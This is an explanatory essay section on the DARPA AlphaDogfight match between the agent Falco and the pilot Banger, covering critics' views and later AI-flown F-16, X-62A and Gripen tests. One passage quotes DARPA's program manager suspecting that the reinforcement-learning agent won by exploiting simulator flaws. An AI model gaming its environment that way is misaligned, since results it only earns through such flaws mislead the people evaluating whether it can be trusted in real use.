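Even a perfectly fair match between Falco and Banger would have tested only a small part of a fighter pilot's job. In each fight, two aircraft fought with only the weapon cone, without missiles, wingmen or ground defenses. There were no rules of engagement (the orders that tell a pilot whom to shoot at and when), and the only other aircraft was always an enemy. The simulated F-16 was an unclassified, open-source model, and the real jet may handle differently enough to matter at the edge of its performance.

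### What missiles and wingmen would change

The AIM-120, the standard American medium-range missile, can hit an aircraft more than 20 miles away, over 35 times the weapon cone's 3,000-foot reach. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Future of Air Warfare* that one-on-one gun fights are "increasingly a relic" and unlikely to feature in future air wars. Colonel Javorsek of DARPA partly agreed. He called dogfights "probably less likely in the future" in an interview quoted by The War Zone, but said the need to handle one would not go away.

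Two of the match's harshest critics think dogfighting still matters. Guy Snodgrass, a former instructor at the Navy's TOPGUN school, and John Venable, a former F-16 pilot, both told Business Insider that pilots have to be ready for a close fight in case their long-range weapons don't end the fight first (*Former Navy TOPGUN instructor says the AI that defeated a human pilot*).

Short-range missiles would have changed that close fight too. At a closing speed of 900 knots, two aircraft take about four seconds to close from 9,000 feet to 3,000. A pilot with a heat-seeking missile could fire it head-on before Falco could do any damage with the cone. But Falco could have fired one as well, and the Navy commander expected an AI to be quicker at it. So missiles would have made Falco's gun attack less useful without clearly helping Banger.

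Adding wingmen to the fight might have hurt Falco more. Lockheed Martin's team reported that Falco often had only a little health left after a head-on pass. That is enough to win a duel, but a second enemy arriving a few seconds later would have had an easy kill. In a two-against-two fight, an agent also has to choose which opponent to attack and when to help its partner, and Falco never had to learn either skill.

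### Was it "AI theater"?

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studied human interaction with autonomous systems at Duke University, called the event "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She appreciated that the Defense Department wanted to show it was at the cutting edge of AI, but said "this simply is not it". She suspected DARPA had picked dogfighting because it is cool and relatively easy to program.

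DARPA's Tim Grayson more or less admitted that the contest suited AI when he called dogfighting "a closed-world problem". The rules are fixed, everything that matters is inside the simulation, and each fight ends with a clear result, so an agent can practice as often as its developers can afford. Snodgrass made the same point as a criticism, telling Business Insider that AI does "phenomenally well" at a narrow job in a static environment and that Banger was "playing the AI's game".

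Cummings still called this kind of development "critical" because it builds knowledge, and she hoped that "much tougher tasks" would follow, something "truly DARPA-hard". FedScoop notes that the ACE program already planned to move on to escorting strike aircraft and suppressing enemy fire.

Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, called the charge that the contest was theater an "oversimplification". He expected another example of a machine outperforming a human to motivate research into wider uses of AI. His employer sells AI work to the government, so he had some stake in enthusiasm for AI. But he granted that the result did not prove algorithms were ready to replace pilots, and Cummings had not denied that an easy demonstration could lead to useful research. They differed mainly over how much credit the demonstration itself deserved.

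Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, applauded the effort and thought China's plans for AI made rapid progress more urgent. But he warned against over-hyping the competition and wanted more dialogue between the United States, Russia and China about AI in war.

In a sense, the "theater" was deliberate, because Javorsek could not earn fighter pilots' respect without an audience. He told Aviation Week that he would call the event a success if it convinced "even a couple of pilots" that the agent was making smart decisions. A livestreamed match against a respected pilot is a sensible way to persuade them, but it also encourages viewers to read more into the score than the test can support.

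### What DARPA claimed

On the day of the match, DARPA's people were mostly careful. Justin Mock, who co-hosted the broadcast, called the result "a giant leap" but said it in no way settled what AI pilots would be able to do. The match clearly supports his narrower claim, quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, that "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works".

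Javorsek, who managed the program, was more skeptical than some of the critics. He told Pressman that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". The Next Web quotes him as saying that simulation is "doomed to succeed", and that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". He thought, in other words, that a flaw in the simulator might have helped the AI win. Reinforcement learning is prone to exploiting such flaws because it rewards whatever works in the simulation, whether or not it would work in an aircraft.

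He also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would take about ten years to get such a system into a combat jet like the F-16, assuming DARPA already had a perfect system in 2020. The estimate therefore covers only the time needed to put the technology into service. He thought the system would more likely end up in uncrewed aircraft, and that an agent flying the entire aircraft by itself was "still quite a ways off".

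Other statements went further. David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said in a speech that the tools were "now ready" for weapons designers to use, according to the Center for Public Integrity. He spoke at the opening of the final event, before Falco fought Banger. In slides from March 2021, Javorsek listed it as "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. That may turn out to be true, but the trials did not test it, because nobody in them flew with AI assistance. Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, was more accurate when he said that algorithms could outperform humans "in virtual dogfights".

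The critics and DARPA agreed on most of the facts, including that the problem was narrow, that the agent had perfect information, and that it was not ready for combat. Much of the dispute was about publicity, and the critics had a point about Honey's speech and Javorsek's later slide. The two sides also disagreed about how much dogfighting matters as a step towards something harder.

### Is dogfighting a good first step?

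DARPA's main argument for starting with dogfights was that pilots start with them too. In Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet*, Javorsek said that other projects had "tended to fixate" on combat beyond visual range. In his view, an AI had to show that it could dogfight before anyone sent it ahead to attack air defenses. The Navy commander's experience in The War Zone seems to support this order, since the commander had yet to meet a pilot who was above average at basic fighter maneuvers but struggled with other missions.

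Skill at dogfighting is weaker evidence of wider ability in an AI than in a person. A pilot who is good at dogfighting has also learned to manage speed and altitude, keep track of other aircraft and stay calm under pressure, skills that help elsewhere. An agent that has trained only on gun duels may have learned nothing else. Chess programs have beaten every human for decades without becoming any better at other kinds of strategy.

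The argument for dogfighting is stronger when the goal is to build trust in AI, because every fighter pilot knows what good dogfighting looks like and can judge an agent that does it. Dogfighting also forced engineers to find a way to let an AI fly a fighter hard without losing the aircraft. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, made this case in Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. He called dogfighting "the problem to solve" so that the school could start testing AI in the air, and said the lessons applied to any task.

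### AI agents in a real F-16

The most direct reply to the complaint about simulation came in September 2023, when the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024, in *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace*.

The dogfights lasted about two weeks. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfights, probably by mistake, since Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) gives the same dates as Defense News. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force said how many dogfights there were.

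The agents first flew defensively, to build confidence in their safety, and then flew offensively. Some fights started head-to-head and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage. This is a broader test than Banger's match, in which every fight had a neutral start. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which must be their combined closing speed, because F-16s don't dogfight that fast.

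Unlike Falco, these agents had to follow training rules. Colonel Valpiani of the Test Pilot School told Defense One that trust in the ACE program meant "compliance with these well-codified norms" while still achieving the aims of the fight. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that, according to a DARPA video, the X-62A never broke human norms for safe flight. That is the program's own assessment, but the published distance of 2,000 feet, four times the usual minimum, is consistent with it.

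If the agents also obeyed the rule on gun angles, they could not have used the head-on gun attack that won Falco its first four fights. In that case, the flights show little about whether the attack would work in a real aircraft and are a better test of the turning and positioning that decided the fifth fight.

The engineers also had to teach the agents not to break the aircraft. Hefron, the ACE manager, said the earlier simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. This seems to conflict with reports that Falco stayed within the F-16's limits. One possible explanation is that the load a real F-16 can safely take depends on what it is carrying and how fast it is rolling, so an agent could stay at 9 G and still damage the jet.

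Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could turn the AI off. They switched between agents during the flights but never had to take over during the dogfights. This is good evidence that an AI can dogfight in a real fighter without crashing it, at least under training rules.

Snodgrass had predicted that Falco's algorithm would have "crashed and burned pretty quick" in a real dogfight. The X-62A flights don't refute this, because the aircraft was not flying the 2020 version of Falco. Kohler reports that the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Hefron said that gaps between simulation and flight remained even then. Snodgrass may well have been right about the agent that beat Banger, but engineers evidently solved the problem within about three years.

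### Who won?

The Air Force and DARPA did not publish the score, citing national security. Hefron told reporters that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing". He had a point, because the main aim was to show that the tests could be safe. But one would need the score to check the 5–0 result against real flight. We can't infer the score from the secrecy, since the Air Force would have reason to hide either a very good result or a very bad one.

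In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during mock dogfights. The Associated Press watched the flight, and the Los Angeles Times published its story. *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader for a historic* (2024) states that some versions of the AI "are already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". The story does not attribute this claim to any pilot or give the number of fights or wins. It cites the test pilots on other points, such as the need to test in the air and their reluctance to face AI-flown enemies without AI aircraft of their own.

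Kendall gave a more modest account a few days later. Sandboxx's *The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* quotes him as saying that the opponent had "two or three thousand hours of experience" and that "it was roughly an even fight". He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. He saw three versions of the AI in ten or a dozen situations, so both accounts could be true if some versions were winning and others were not.

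Kendall's account is weak evidence because he was a passenger on a single flight and a strong supporter of the Air Force's plan for more than 1,000 uncrewed, AI-enabled aircraft. His support should, if anything, have made him generous to the AI. Yet he described an even fight against a pilot about as experienced as Banger, which is a much worse result for the AI than 5–0, despite almost four more years of development. This is what one would expect if the conditions in 2020 had added a lot to Falco's margin. In the real aircraft, the agents had to obey training rules and use slightly noisy data, while the human pilot was in a familiar cockpit.

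The fights Kendall saw included simulated short-range missiles as well as guns. "Guns only" therefore no longer fairly describes what AI agents have done in the air, though "one against one" still did in 2024.

### Beyond visual range

By 2026, AI dogfighting was no longer unusual. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September of that year, reports that AI systems "routinely fly mock dogfights" within visual range and that combat beyond it is the next step. (CCA stands for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's planned drone wingmen.)

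By July 2026, an AI agent was also flying one of the VENOM F-16s, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) describes the modification as a kit that can be added to standard F-16s without changing their core software and that lets the pilot hand control to the AI with a switch. The kit makes it easier to test several agents in the air at once. The announcement includes no combat results, so it doesn't show that the agents fight any better.

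The VENOM aircraft will serve a DARPA program called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which focuses on groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a general and the manager of AIR, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern war and how far people could trust it there. Cummings and Snodgrass had made a similar point six years earlier.

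A Swedish project reached long-range combat sooner. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights in May and June 2025 in which an AI agent called Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter. On the third, it fought a crewed Gripen D with simulated missiles. The Gripen E found its target with its own sensors, and both sides also had help from a radar aircraft. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs they cut off outside data to test how the agent performed without it.

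Centaur is evidence against the idea that an AI has to learn dogfighting first. Saab and its partner Helsing started with long-range combat, and their preparations for flight testing took only about six months. They might add dogfighting later. But they did not publish a score either. Saab's chief innovation officer, Marcus Wandt, said only that it is "not a given" that a pilot would beat such an opponent, and Saab has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells fighters.

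The complaint about missing wingmen still stands, because fights with more than one aircraft per side have taken longer than DARPA expected. A schedule that Breaking Defense published in September 2020 put live one-on-one dogfights in early 2023, two against one by that autumn, and two against two by the end of the year. The one-on-one dogfights took place about six months late. In August 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, Valpiani's successor at AIR, still called the move from single aircraft to groups a "planned evolution" in Shephard Media's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*.

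The complaint about rules of engagement also still stands. The Gripen's agent told its pilot when to shoot, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Kendall said after his flight that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but also promised that there would always be human oversight. In the X-62A dogfights, the Gripen tests and the 2026 infrared intercepts, the organizers had chosen the target in advance, so no agent had to work out whether the aircraft ahead was an enemy, an ally or an airliner.
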